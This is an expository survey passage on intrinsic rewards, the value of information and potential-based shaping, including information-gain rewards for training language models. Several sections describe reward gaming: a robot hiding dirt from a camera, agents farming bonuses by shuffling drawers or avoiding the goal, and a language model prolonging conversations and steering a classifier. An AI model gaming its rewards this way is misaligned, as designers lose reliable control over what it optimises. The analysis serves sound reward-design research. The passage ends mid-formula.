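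score = |entropy of states visited − entropy under random play| / entropy under random play

and comes to favour the choice with the higher score. The idea is that an agent that differs greatly from random play must be exerting some control over its environment.

Over five runs, the method had the agent seek surprise in the still maze and avoid it in Tetris, and the agent did well in both. The method was less successful when the agent had to catch butterflies that flew around at random. On a large map, the agent avoided surprise by catching more than half of the butterflies, which stopped them moving. On a small map, seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy about equally. The method settled on seeking surprise, and the agent left the butterflies alone.

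Because the score measures how much the agent can change the entropy, it is also vulnerable to noise that the agent can trigger. Suppose one of six actions fills an otherwise blank view with random black and white pixels for one step. A random agent sees this static on a sixth of its steps, for an entropy of 0.41 bits per pixel. Always taking the action raises the entropy to 1 bit, a change of about 142%, while never taking it lowers the entropy to zero, a change of 100%, so the method would favor the static. Hugessen and colleagues' test environments contained nothing like this, so no one has yet observed the failure.

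Berseth also co-wrote the papers on all three combined methods, so most of the evidence on surprise avoidance comes from one group of collaborators.

### How the agents compare

In the table, "would" marks behaviour inferred from a reward formula or from an argument about ideal agents. The other entries describe agents that researchers have trained or simulated.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Noisy source | Blank wall | Its own sensors | Its surroundings |
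|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Watches it or triggers it | Would leave | Would scramble them if it couldn't predict the result | Disturbs them repeatedly |
| Information gain about fixed facts | Moves on | Would leave while anything remained to be learned | Would not consistently rewrite them | Explores them |
| Information gain about changing states | Keeps watching | Leaves to find moving objects | Would gain nothing from observations it wrote itself | Leaves moving objects moving |
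| Familiar states (SMiRL) | Avoids it or switches it off | Stays | Would fix them on one picture | Steadies them if it can't escape |
| Stable beliefs about hidden objects (IC2) | Finds it and stops it | Leaves to find moving objects | Would depend on whether its world model still tracked hidden objects | Freezes, traps or shoots what moves |
| Opposed aims, in turns | Enters and leaves | Returns to it | Control would fix them and Explore would undo this | Explores, then may lock itself in |
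| Whichever of seeking or avoiding surprise changes entropy more | Would choose it if it could trigger enough noise | Leaves if exploring changes entropy more | Would rewrite them in whichever direction changed entropy more | Explores still places and steadies some disrupted ones |

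## Which of these behaviours would an agent avoid if it valued information only for its use?

An agent that valued information only for its use would avoid most of the behaviours that raise intrinsic rewards, because it would learn nothing from them that would change what it does next. It would still adopt some where noise, disorder or ignorance is useful in itself. This argument rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and it applies to an ideal agent that maximises its expected task reward. No one has trained such an agent to test these predictions.

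### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one action, a, and can first make a free observation with several possible results, e. Let EU(a | e) be the task reward it expects from action a once it has seen result e. Then

value of choosing before = max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ]

value of choosing after = Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ]

where both sums run over the possible results. Let a* be the action the agent would choose before looking. Whatever result it sees, it can still choose a*, so its best action at that point is worth at least as much as a*. Averaging over the results shows that choosing after the observation is worth at least as much as choosing before it. The two values are equal if a* remains a best action after every possible result. Otherwise, choosing after is worth more, and the difference is the value of the information.

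Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each state. It can't do worse than it would with one national regime, because it could still set the same regime in every state.

Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the idea in the 1920s, before Good's proof. The theorem is about what the agent expects before it looks, so a particular observation can still mislead it.

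### The highest price worth paying

A robot has to deliver a parcel across a river. Taking the long road earns it 4 points. Crossing the bridge earns 10 points if the bridge is sound and loses 20 if it isn't. The robot thinks the bridge is sound with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point from crossing. Without more information, it takes the road.

A sensor can test the bridge, and its reading is right 90% of the time whether or not the bridge is sound:

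- With probability 0.66, the reading is "sound". The chance that the bridge is sound rises to about 95%, crossing is worth about 8.64 points, and the robot crosses.
- With probability 0.34, the reading is "unsound", and the robot takes the road for 4 points.

With the sensor, the robot expects 0.66 × 8.64 + 0.34 × 4 = 7.06 points. It should therefore give up at most 3.06 points for the reading. The table compares sensors of different accuracy.

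| Sensor's accuracy | Expected information gain | Expected reward with the reading | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 bits | 4.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.46 bits | 7.06 | 3.06 |
| 100% | 0.88 bits | 8.20 | 4.20 |

One reading from the 60% sensor provides some information but is worthless. Crossing is better than taking the road only if the bridge is more than 80% likely to be sound, and a "sound" reading raises the probability only to 78%.

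### When free information can hurt

Good's theorem has several assumptions, and free information can lower the expected reward when one of them fails. Ahmed and Salow note that information is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and loses no other opportunities. If an observation isn't free, the agent has to compare what it would give up with the observation's value, as the robot did.

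Making the observation must also leave the options and their value unchanged. Skyrms cites a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers to choose without knowing.

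In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would pick without any evidence and puts $1 in it. Someone then offers you a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. You are sure to get the dollar if you don't read the note, but if you do, you will follow it and get 90 cents on average.

The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows what can happen when it isn't. Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A mild bet wins or loses $1, and a wild bet wins $2 or loses $10. She can also decline to bet. Without further evidence she expects nothing from the mild bet. If she sees the first toss land heads, the probability of a second head should rise to 2/3, which makes the mild bet on heads worth 33 cents. But she might overreact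 and take the wild bet, which by her present judgement would lose $2 on average. If ε is the chance that she overreacts, then

value of looking = (1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

This is negative when ε is more than 1/7, so Ann should refuse to look. Her choice should depend on how likely she thinks she is to overreact, not on whether she actually would. Neth points out that any physical agent can malfunction, including an AI agent. Someone could also choose true information in order to manipulate the agent, which is another reason for it to refuse.

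The agent also has to recognise what it has observed. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. From a glance, you learn only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. If the hand is at 53, you can't rule out 52 or 54, so you think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. A bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1. Neither is worth buying before you look, but after looking you would always buy the one that loses. You could avoid this if you knew which three positions the glance had left open, because the true one is always in the middle. Ahmed and Salow argue that you may not learn even that from a glance, though philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work this way.

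The theorem also depends on how the agent ranks its actions. Skyrms considers Newcomb's problem, in which a tester has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent can also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by how good the world is likely to be, given that the agent takes it, so it favours taking only the closed box. But an agent that looked inside the closed box first would take both boxes whatever it saw. If the tester's predictions are also accurate for people who look, taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so an evidential agent would refuse a free look.

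### Value from knowledge and value from position

The theorem compares deciding before one observation with deciding after it. An exploring agent makes many observations, and it often has to move to get them. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, handle this by treating learning as part of the decision problem. The agent's situation includes both its physical state and everything it has observed so far. They divide the value of that situation into two parts:

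value of opportunity = best expected reward from the present state with the agent's initial beliefs

value of information = best expected reward from the present state with its current beliefs − value of opportunity

Standing near a known goal raises the value of opportunity. Searching an empty part of a maze raises the value of information, because it leaves less to search.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for 21 points per step, or spend 5 points to crawl to a nearby bush. The bush has a 10% chance of offering food worth 150 points per step and is otherwise bare. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420 points. If the caterpillar goes to the bush and tries to eat, it can stay if there is food and return to the weed if there isn't. That plan is worth

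−5 + 0.95 × [ 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 ] ≈ 600 points

where 3,000 is the value of eating at the bush forever, and 374 is the value of finding it bare and crawling back. The caterpillar should therefore explore, although it will probably find nothing.

An agent that ignored its own ability to learn would never go to the bush, because it would compare staying on the weed forever, worth 420 points, with going to the bush and staying there whatever it found, worth 280. Lidayan and colleagues argue that common reinforcement learning algorithms overlook the value of information in much the same way, which is why designers add intrinsic rewards.

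If the caterpillar could learn for free, before leaving the weed, whether the bush had food, good news would raise its expected reward from 600 points to 2,845, and bad news would lower it to 420. The average is about 662 points, so the news is worth about 62. By Lidayan and colleagues' definition, the bad news has a value of −180 points, because it lowers the expected reward by that much. But the bad news is still useful, since it prevents a wasted trip that would have lost the caterpillar 69 points. Scoring news by the loss it prevents gives the same value on average, but never a negative one. That difference matters if a designer turns the value of information into a reward.

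### Noise and chaos

An agent that values information only for its use has no reason to watch a television that it knows shows only random static, because nothing on the screen would change its later choices. Lidayan and colleagues use television as their example of information with no value. The agent would be indifferent if watching had no downside and it had nothing better to do, but watching usually takes time. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching for 100 steps before collecting 10 points reduces their present value to about 3.7 points. An agent that wasn't sure the static was random might watch for a while in case it contained a useful message.

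Random numbers can be useful for hiding the agent's next move. Icard's *Why Be Random?* says that standard Bayesian decision theory allows an agent to choose at random only when its options look equally good. An opponent can make them look equally good. Suppose the agent calls heads or tails and earns a point if its opponent calls the other side. An opponent who can predict every call will win every round, but an agent that follows a coin its opponent can't see will win half of them. Each toss is then worth half a point, so the agent would seek out noise, but only as much as it needed for the game. Randomness can also help a robot with no memory, which might circle forever through identical rooms if it always turned left.

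The same reasoning applies to causing chaos. The agent wouldn't stir a tank of marbles to see where they ended up, unless something depended on their positions. It would cause disorder for a practical purpose, such as shuffling cards before a game, and it would break things to learn about them if the information was worth the loss. For example, it might strike one match from a full box to learn whether the others are likely to work, but it wouldn't test its only match. Good's theorem gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking things whose loss doesn't affect its task reward.

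### Shaken coins and manufactured puzzles

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for correctly naming which face of the coin under the cup is up. If it has seen heads, it expects 1 point. Shaking the cup lowers this to 0.5, and looking again brings it back to 1. The second look is worth half a point only because the shake lost half a point. The agent gains nothing by shaking the cup and looking again, and it loses time, so it doesn't shake the cup.

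An agent that valued information only for its use would shake if a new position could be better than the old one. If it earned the point only when the coin showed heads, and the coin showed tails, it would shake and look until heads came up.

The agent would also ignore the device that encrypts a regular string and later reveals the key. Both the device and the key are worthless to the agent unless some choice depends on the string. If the string contained a reliable report on the robot's bridge, the robot should sacrifice up to 4.2 points for the key, however long the string was.

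Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds when an agent's beliefs change without outside observation, for instance because it has thought about a problem, if the agent trusts the process. This trust requires that its present probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. An agent that meets this condition would work on a puzzle if the answer could improve its choices enough to justify the effort. It might also make puzzles for practice if solving them built a skill it expected to need, and it would have a reason to stop once further puzzles no longer improved the skill.

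### Forgetting and relearning

Forgetting is the reverse of receiving free information. Under the same assumptions, the theorem implies that an agent with less information can't expect to choose better. If the agent damaged its model of a corridor and then relearned it, it would navigate worse in the meantime and end up with the same model it had before.

The agent might still choose to forget for several reasons:

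- *Memory can be costly.* If storage is full or searching it is slow, the agent should discard the records that it least expects to need. It might later have to relearn something, but it would treat that as a cost.
- *Ignorance can help in bargaining.* Suppose the agent is selling a car and doesn't know the lowest price its owner would accept. If the buyer knows this, the buyer can't press the agent to go down to that price. The theorem doesn't apply here because the buyer reacts to what the agent knows.
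- *The agent may not trust itself with the information.* Like Ann, it might expect to overreact to a fact, and deleting the fact would prevent this.

If the task reward were given for suspense, the agent might even forget a crime novel in order to read it again. It would then value the experience of finding out, which an agent that values information only for its use does not.

### Evidence in instalments

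Viteri and colleagues found that rewards for absolute or Hellinger change can favour learning three hidden bits one at a time over learning four at once. Suppose the agent instead earns 1 point for naming all four bits. It expects 1 point if it learns all four, and half a point if it learns three and guesses the other. It therefore chooses to learn all four, and splitting the evidence into more steps adds nothing to its task reward.

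Gathering information in instalments can still be the better choice if the agent can stop early. Suppose a prize is behind one of four doors, and the agent loses 1 point for each door it tests or 3 points for a map that shows the right door. If it tests one door at a time, it loses only 2.25 points on average, because it often finds the prize before the third test.

Pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. One reading from the 60% sensor is worth nothing to the robot at the bridge. But two "sound" readings with independent errors would raise the probability that the bridge is sound to 84%, enough to make crossing better than the road. The pair is worth 0.36 points. A robot that judged each reading by its effect on the next choice would never give up points for the first.

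Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, criticise a rule called the knowledge gradient for this kind of short-sightedness. The rule scores an observation by how much it would improve the quality of an immediate decision, and in some problems it chooses a worse action forever. Their own rule keeps the following ratio as low as possible:

(expected loss from not taking the best action)² / information gain about which action is best

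The rule can assign value to a weak clue before the clue changes any decision, and it assigns none to facts that have no bearing on which action is best. Russo and Van Roy describe it as a manageable substitute for planning many steps ahead, which usually requires too much computation.

### Hiding from surprise

An agent that values information only for its use has no reason to face a blank wall, since predictable views don't add to its task reward. It will enter an unpredictable place if it expects more task reward there, and stay out if the place is dangerous. Lidayan and colleagues interpret rewards for avoiding surprise as a rough signal that unpredictable places have a low value of opportunity, but they have a low value only near real hazards.

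The agent may also stay put because the expected benefit of exploring is too small. If the chance of food on the bush were below about 2.8%, the caterpillar would do better to eat the weed for life without ever checking the bush. An observer might not be able to tell this caterpillar from one that was avoiding surprise. But if the possible reward at the bush were raised, only the caterpillar that values information for its use would go to look.

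### What the theorem does not rule out

The value of information grows with the stakes. If every payoff in the bridge example were a thousand times larger, the robot would give up as many as 3,060 points for the 90% sensor. It may also be willing to harm others to get information. If the robot could test the bridge only by driving a heavy truck over it while people were crossing, and the task reward didn't count injuries, the test would not reduce its reward, and by Good's theorem it would have reason to run the test. An agent that values information only for its use can therefore investigate more aggressively than a curious one when much depends on the answer.

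The agent's own estimates can also be wrong. If it wrongly estimates a 1% chance that a television will show a code worth 1,000 points, it will value watching at up to 10 points. An ideal agent would lower that estimate as it watched, but a limited learner might keep finding apparent patterns in the static. Comparing many possible investigations makes this worse because, if the estimates contain random errors, the investigation that looks most valuable is likely to be one that the agent has overestimated.

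Finally, the theorem applies to whatever task reward the designers wrote, even if it differs from what they wanted. Suppose a cleaning robot earns points when a camera sees no dirt. If the robot knew where the camera can't see, it could earn those points by moving the dirt there. By the theorem, this information has positive value, so the robot should be willing to give up some points to get it. So an agent with no intrinsic reward to game may still learn how to game its task reward.

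### Hiding the keys and finding them

If a designer used the value of information as an intrinsic reward, so that the agent would look only for useful facts, the agent could create a need for information and then be rewarded for meeting it. The following example is a thought experiment.

A storeroom contains a prize worth 10 points, and its key is in one of ten drawers. Opening one drawer locks the others. A scanner shows which drawer contains the key. The agent expects 1 point if it chooses without scanning and 10 if it scans first, so the scan is worth 9 points. An agent with only a task reward scans once, takes the key and collects the prize.

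Now suppose the designer gives a bonus for each observation equal to the expected improvement in the agent's best immediate choice. The agent earns 9 points for the scan. It can then have a machine shuffle the drawers, which lowers its expected task reward from 10 points back to 1. As with the coin under the cup, the agent incurs no penalty for this, and it earns another 9 points when it scans again. If shuffling and scanning take one step each and the discount factor is 0.99, repeating them forever is worth about 448 points. Taking the prize is worth 10, so the agent leaves it in the storeroom.

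Each reward is for information that would help the agent get the prize. Restricting the reward to information about the best action wouldn't help, because the key's location determines which drawer to open, so every scan would earn the agent 3.3 bits.

The result depends partly on how the designer calculates the value. A longer-term calculation would take into account that the agent can always scan again. Not knowing where the key is would then delay the agent by only one step, so each scan would earn about 0.1 points. If the bonus and the task reward had equal weight, the agent would do better to take the prize. But if the designer gave the bonus more than about twice the weight of the task reward, or left the task reward out, the agent would go back to shuffling.

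With the original bonus, the designer could remove the net gain by subtracting 9 points each time the agent shuffled the drawers. Potential-based shaping uses the same principle, adding reward for gains and subtracting it for losses so that they cancel over a round trip.

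## Can an information bonus be added to a task without being gamed?

An information bonus doesn't change the best way to do a task if it depends only on changes in a score, adding reward when the score rises and subtracting it when the score falls. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for scores that depend on the agent's physical state. Later work extends the proof to scores for what the agent has learned. Some bonuses used to train language models only approximate this form, and researchers have seen models exploit versions that depart from it.

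### Why a round trip earns nothing

Let φ be a score that the designer assigns to each state, and γ the discount factor. At every step, potential-based shaping adds

bonus = γ × φ(new state) − φ(old state)

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = γᵀφ_T − φ₀

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel (a telescoping sum). If the scores are bounded, γᵀφ_T shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, which leaves −φ₀. The agent can't influence φ₀, its score before it acted. The bonus therefore lowers every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

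Suppose the score in the storeroom with ten drawers is the reward the agent expects from its best immediate choice, which is 1 point before it scans for the key and 10 points afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a scan earns 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.90 points, and shuffling the drawers loses 10 − 0.99 × 1 = 9.01 points. If an agent that has already scanned shuffles the drawers and scans again, its bonuses come to −9.01 + 0.99 × 8.90, a loss of about 0.20 points. It would lose exactly as much by standing idle for two steps with its score at 10, so it gains nothing over idling by shuffling and scanning again.

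The table compares complete plans. The score drops to zero when the agent opens a drawer, because the episode ends there.

| Plan | Task reward | Sum of bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan once and take the prize | 9.9 | −1 | 8.9 |
| Open a drawer without scanning | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shuffle and scan forever | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When the designer paid for scans and charged nothing for shuffles, the last plan was worth about 448 points.

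### Scores for what the agent has learned

The 1999 proof covers scores that depend on where the agent is, but an information bonus has to depend on what the agent knows. Lidayan and colleagues let φ depend on every observation, action and reward so far, so it can reflect the value of information as well as that of the agent's position. For example, if φ is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs and there is no discounting, the bonus is the fall in entropy.

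Lidayan and colleagues' first theorem is about an outer training process that tries out learning algorithms on many environments and keeps those that collect the most reward while they learn. They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best algorithm unchanged in every environment if and only if it has the potential-based form. The telescoping sum shows that this form is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they take any bonus without the form and construct an environment in which the bonus makes a worse algorithm score highest. Such a bonus might still be harmless in the environment a designer cares about.

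The cancellation also requires the algorithm to plan far enough ahead. If it plans only k steps ahead, the last score, γᵏφ, remains in its total and can lead it to choose worse actions. Lidayan and colleagues show that this reduces its reward over those k steps by at most 2γᵏ times the largest possible score. With scores of up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 7.3 points when the algorithm plans 100 steps ahead and 0.13 points when it plans 500.

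The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where one agent improves its policy over many episodes. Over an episode of N steps,

sum of bonuses = γᴺ × score at the end − score at the start

In the storeroom example, the designer could set the score to zero at the end of the episode. Lidayan and colleagues object to doing this with a score for knowledge, because what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode. But if the final score stays in the sum, a policy that raises it has an advantage over one that only does the task.

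They prove that this advantage fades if the score has an upper limit and never falls. Such a score can rise by any given amount only a limited number of times. After some point in training, no episode can raise it by more than a tiny amount, so the policy that earns the most with the bonus is almost the best one for the task. The theorem doesn't establish when that point comes, and the bonus can distract the agent until then.

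Both conditions matter. Without a ceiling, the score could be the number of different television pictures the agent has seen, and new pictures would earn a bonus in every episode. If the score could fall, doing the task might lower it, and the agent could earn more reward by avoiding the task.

The current accuracy of a world model that forgets does not meet the second condition. Suppose doing the task makes the model forget the corridor, so its error there rises from 2 to 8. An agent scored on that error would lose 6 points by doing its task. In the next episode, it could earn them back by relearning the corridor instead of doing the task again. This could continue for as long as the model kept forgetting.

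Lidayan and colleagues base the bonus on the best accuracy the model has ever reached on a fixed set of test cases. Forgetting and relearning then earns the agent nothing, because the record already includes the earlier accuracy. But forgetting no longer lowers the bonus either, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to keep what it has learned.

They also suggest replacing the test cases from time to time, for example with the ones the model currently predicts worst. That could reopen the loophole, because a forgotten corridor would be among the worst-predicted cases and could enter the new set. The agent could then earn the same bonus again after each replacement.

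### Two arms, 100 levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues compared bonuses in potential-based form with the same or similar bonuses given directly. In the first test, an outer training process taught a small neural network to play a gambling game with two arms and ten pulls. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the network had to work out which was which in each game. Without a bonus, it tried both arms too much at first and learned only gradually to settle on one.

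The score was the number of times the network had pulled the first arm that paid out. Using this score for potential-based shaping sped up training, and the network still reached the best strategy. When the score was given directly as a bonus, the network stayed with the first winning arm for too long and never reached the best strategy. If a player pulls arms at random until one pays out, the poor arm pays out first in one game out of ten, and the direct bonus then rewards the player for sticking with it.

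In the second test, one of 100 levers gave 10 points per pull and the others gave nothing. The score was the number of different levers the agent had tried, and the discount factor was 0.9. Trying a new lever immediately earns a bonus 0.9 points higher than repeating an old one. But it also raises the score by 1, which lowers the bonus by 0.1 points at every later step. After discounting, those losses total 0.9 points and cancel the gain. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to try new levers early without adding to the long-run value of doing so.

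Over 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one but still settled on the lever that gave a reward. For comparison, other agents received a bonus directly for variety in their last ten pulls. Those agents kept switching between the rewarded lever and the rest, because their bonus never ran out.

The third test was the task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car lost 1 point per step until it reached the goal or 200 steps had passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

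- *Current distance, paid directly.* The car went further up the slopes early in training, but then learned to avoid the goal so that it could go on collecting the bonus.
- *Current distance, as potential-based shaping.* The bonus did no harm and gave no help, possibly because the car lost it again each time it rolled back.
- *Greatest distance so far in training, as potential-based shaping.* The car explored further and reached the goal sooner than without a bonus.

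The theorem ensures that the bonus can't change which policy is best, but the second result shows that such a bonus may still be useless for finding that policy. The third score works better because it counts the distance the agent has learned to reach, which the agent keeps when the car rolls back.

### A television that stops paying

Lidayan and colleagues also converted the prediction-error reward that made agents watch noisy televisions. They used a row of places numbered 0 to 7. The agent started at 0 and could move left or right, and the task reward was at 7. At places 1 and 2, a third action moved the agent to one of those two places at random, like a television switching between two channels. An agent that weighted prediction error heavily enough learned to keep repeating this action and earned almost no task reward.

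The researchers replaced the prediction error with two scores. The first was the error of a fixed model that never learned, which made some places permanently more interesting than others. The second was the best accuracy the agent's own world model had reached on a fixed set of moves, including some by the television. Watching the television could raise this accuracy only briefly, and going back and forth between places 1 and 2 added nothing to the first score. Over 20 runs, agents with both scores found the task reward sooner than agents with no bonus and did not get stuck at the television.

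The speed of that discovery is weaker evidence than the escape from the television, because the researchers chose the fixed model's errors by hand. The errors were zero at the start, 1 at the next three places and 3 at the four furthest, so the score already led the agent toward the goal. An agent working from camera images would need a learned substitute, which might lead it somewhere else.

The guarantee also rules out no behavior when an agent has no task reward. Every policy then earns the same task reward, so an agent that watched television forever would satisfy the theorem. Potential-based shaping therefore can't fix the agents that Burda and colleagues trained on curiosity alone.

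### When information gain is too small

The theorems do not establish how quickly an agent will find the best policy. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, October 2026) examines agents that add information gain directly to their reward. It measures regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows its environment and always acts optimally. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the agent never stops losing reward.

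An agent that has tried an action only a few times may have underestimated it through bad luck. An exploration bonus should be large enough to cover that error, so that the agent tries the action again. After N tries, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the information gain from one more try shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N. The table sets both to 1 at the first try.

| Tries | Error to cover | Information gain | Information gain with weight 10 |
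|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A larger weight only delays the point at which the bonus becomes too small. Kandemir and Çelikok construct an environment with four states and two actions. In it, an agent that always picks the action with the highest total has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently giving up the best action. Standard active inference agents pick actions partly at random, so they never abandon one completely. Their regret still grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because they keep choosing worse actions.

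Active inference also rewards information about hidden states. In a random environment, this information never runs out, as with the coin under the cup. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this part of the reward can cause lasting losses on a task even if the agent knows the rules and rewards exactly.

The bonus can be repaired by replacing the information gain with its square root, which shrinks at the same rate as the error, and scaling it to the range of rewards at stake. The agent's regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. For a fixed task, however, this guarantee is no better than the one for bonuses calculated from the estimated value of each action, and it is worse when actions can lead to many different states.

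The repaired bonus helps when new goals depend on the data the agent has already collected. An opponent could look at those data and pick a goal for which the agent's estimates are badly wrong. A bonus tailored to one goal at a time can then fail, with regret growing almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The repaired bonus covers all goals at once because information gain about the environment's rules doesn't depend on the goal. This includes goals the agent sets for itself from its experience. These proofs are for the worst case, so an agent in an ordinary environment may do better.

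### Paying a language model for each search

Language models that search for answers have sparse rewards, the problem exploration bonuses were meant to fix. In a common training method, the model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

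Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, therefore add a reward after each search:

reward = probability of the correct answer after the search − probability before it

The training program knows the correct answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. After the final turn, the model is rewarded for how closely its answer matches the correct one. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods, with the largest reduction in training data for smaller models. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses the same signal. *IG-Search* (2026) gives a related reward for each search query. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 43.0% of questions correctly, 1.6 percentage points more than with the best method that scored only whole attempts.

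*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) measures a model's beliefs by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. It proves that falls in entropy add up over a search. But a model can become certain of a wrong answer, so the paper bases its reward on the logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer instead. Suppose a model gives the right answer and a wrong one a probability of one half each, and a misleading document moves these to 1% and 99%. A reward for reducing entropy would encourage this mistake, because entropy falls by 0.92 bits, but the paper's reward penalizes it, because the logarithm of the right answer's probability falls by 5.6 bits.

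Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% on seven sets of questions with the bonus, compared with 29.9% without it. They conclude that too large a weight on information gain does harm, but the evidence for this is thin because accuracy went up and down as the weight rose. It was 32.7% at a weight of 0.2, 31.5% at 0.4, 34.6% at 0.6, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1, all higher than without the bonus.

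### Who computes the beliefs?

When a model's reward is calculated from its own beliefs, the model may be able to change those beliefs. Other systems take the beliefs from a model that isn't being trained. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students, with a bonus for finding out how each student liked to learn. A second, fixed model guessed the student's learning style from the conversation. Agarwal and colleagues asked a language model how strongly it believed a hypothesis before and after it saw the evidence, and used the change to guide a search for surprising findings.

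| Reward | What supplies the beliefs | Does a loss of confidence cost reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model in training | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | The model in training, with and without documents | Yes |
| *CIGPO* | A frozen copy of the model | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues, best versions | A frozen classifier | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A language model questioned before and after the evidence | No, a large shift in either direction counts as surprising |

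Agarwal and colleagues' search only chooses which hypotheses to test, so it can't raise its reward by changing the model's beliefs. It could still favour topics the model knows little about at the start, where ordinary facts would look like discoveries.

*InfoPO* (2026) instead compares the model's next action with what it would have been if the user's reply were hidden, and rewards the model for asking questions whose answers change that action. This is closer to the value of information, because the model earns no reward for a reply that doesn't affect what it does. But a change of action isn't necessarily an improvement, so a model could earn the reward by letting its next action depend on irrelevant details of the reply. *InfoPO* adds a reward for the final outcome, which should discourage this.

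### Starting out less sure

Under Wang and colleagues' reward, the gains from one attempt telescope:

sum of gains = confidence after the last search − confidence before the first

Here confidence means the probability of the correct answer. If it goes from 0.30 to 0.50, 0.40 and then 0.90, the changes are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.50, which add up to 0.60. A model can't raise this sum by lowering its confidence partway through and then raising it again. It could under the Twenty Questions reward of Auzina and colleagues, which ignores losses and would give the same attempt 0.70.

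The sum also rises if the model starts out less sure. If training lowered the starting confidence from 0.30 to 0.10 and left the final confidence at 0.90, the sum would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 although the model's final answers were no better. The effect is larger with a logarithmic reward, where the same change doubles the gain from 1.6 to 3.2 bits and a starting confidence of 0.001 would bring it to 9.8 bits. In Hu and colleagues' reward, the model's confidence without documents serves as the starting confidence.

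This is an inference from the formulas, and no one appears to have reported it in a trained model. The training method also discourages it, because all attempts at a question start from the same confidence and none can beat the others by lowering that confidence. Wang and colleagues also block training from adjusting the model's probabilities directly to increase the reward. Starting confidence could still drift down as a side effect of other changes, and a designer who then kept the version with the largest bonus would be selecting for that drift.

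*CIGPO* closes this route completely by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model. But the copy goes out of date as training continues, so the model may be rewarded for looking up information that it has already learned and the copy hasn't.

### What models have exploited

Wan and colleagues did see their teaching model game some versions of its bonus. One version rewarded the model after every turn according to the classifier's confidence in the student's true learning style. The model learned to prolong conversations, and fewer of them finished within the limit. With two possible styles and a classifier that is 90% sure of the right one, each extra turn adds 0.4 points, so ten turns give twice as much as five. If the bonus is the change in confidence, the total is 0.4 points however long the conversation lasts. Models with a bonus of that kind did not prolong their conversations.

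Another version rewarded the classifier's certainty whether or not the classifier was right. In the paper's example, a student says it prefers stories, but the teacher insists on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and suggest that the model was steering the classifier toward labeling every student as the same type. They attribute the behavior mainly to the task reward, which ignored what each student wanted. Potential-based shaping couldn't have prevented this, because it preserves the best policy for the task reward as written.

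The bonuses for changes in confidence worked well, but perhaps not for the reason the theorem gives. An automated judge preferred the personalisation of models trained with them to that of a model trained without a bonus in about three quarters of comparisons. If the bonus had left the best policy unchanged and both models had reached it, they should have personalised equally well. One explanation is that the model without a bonus had not finished learning. Another is that Wan and colleagues' formula subtracts nothing when a conversation ends, so the model keeps its reward for having revealed the student's style. In that case the bonus changed the task in a way the designers wanted.

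The clearest case of a language model sacrificing its answers for a bonus based on its beliefs involves stated confidence instead of information gain. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained models to answer a question and state their confidence c, with the following rewards:

reward if correct = 1 − w × (1 − c)²

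reward if wrong = −w × c²

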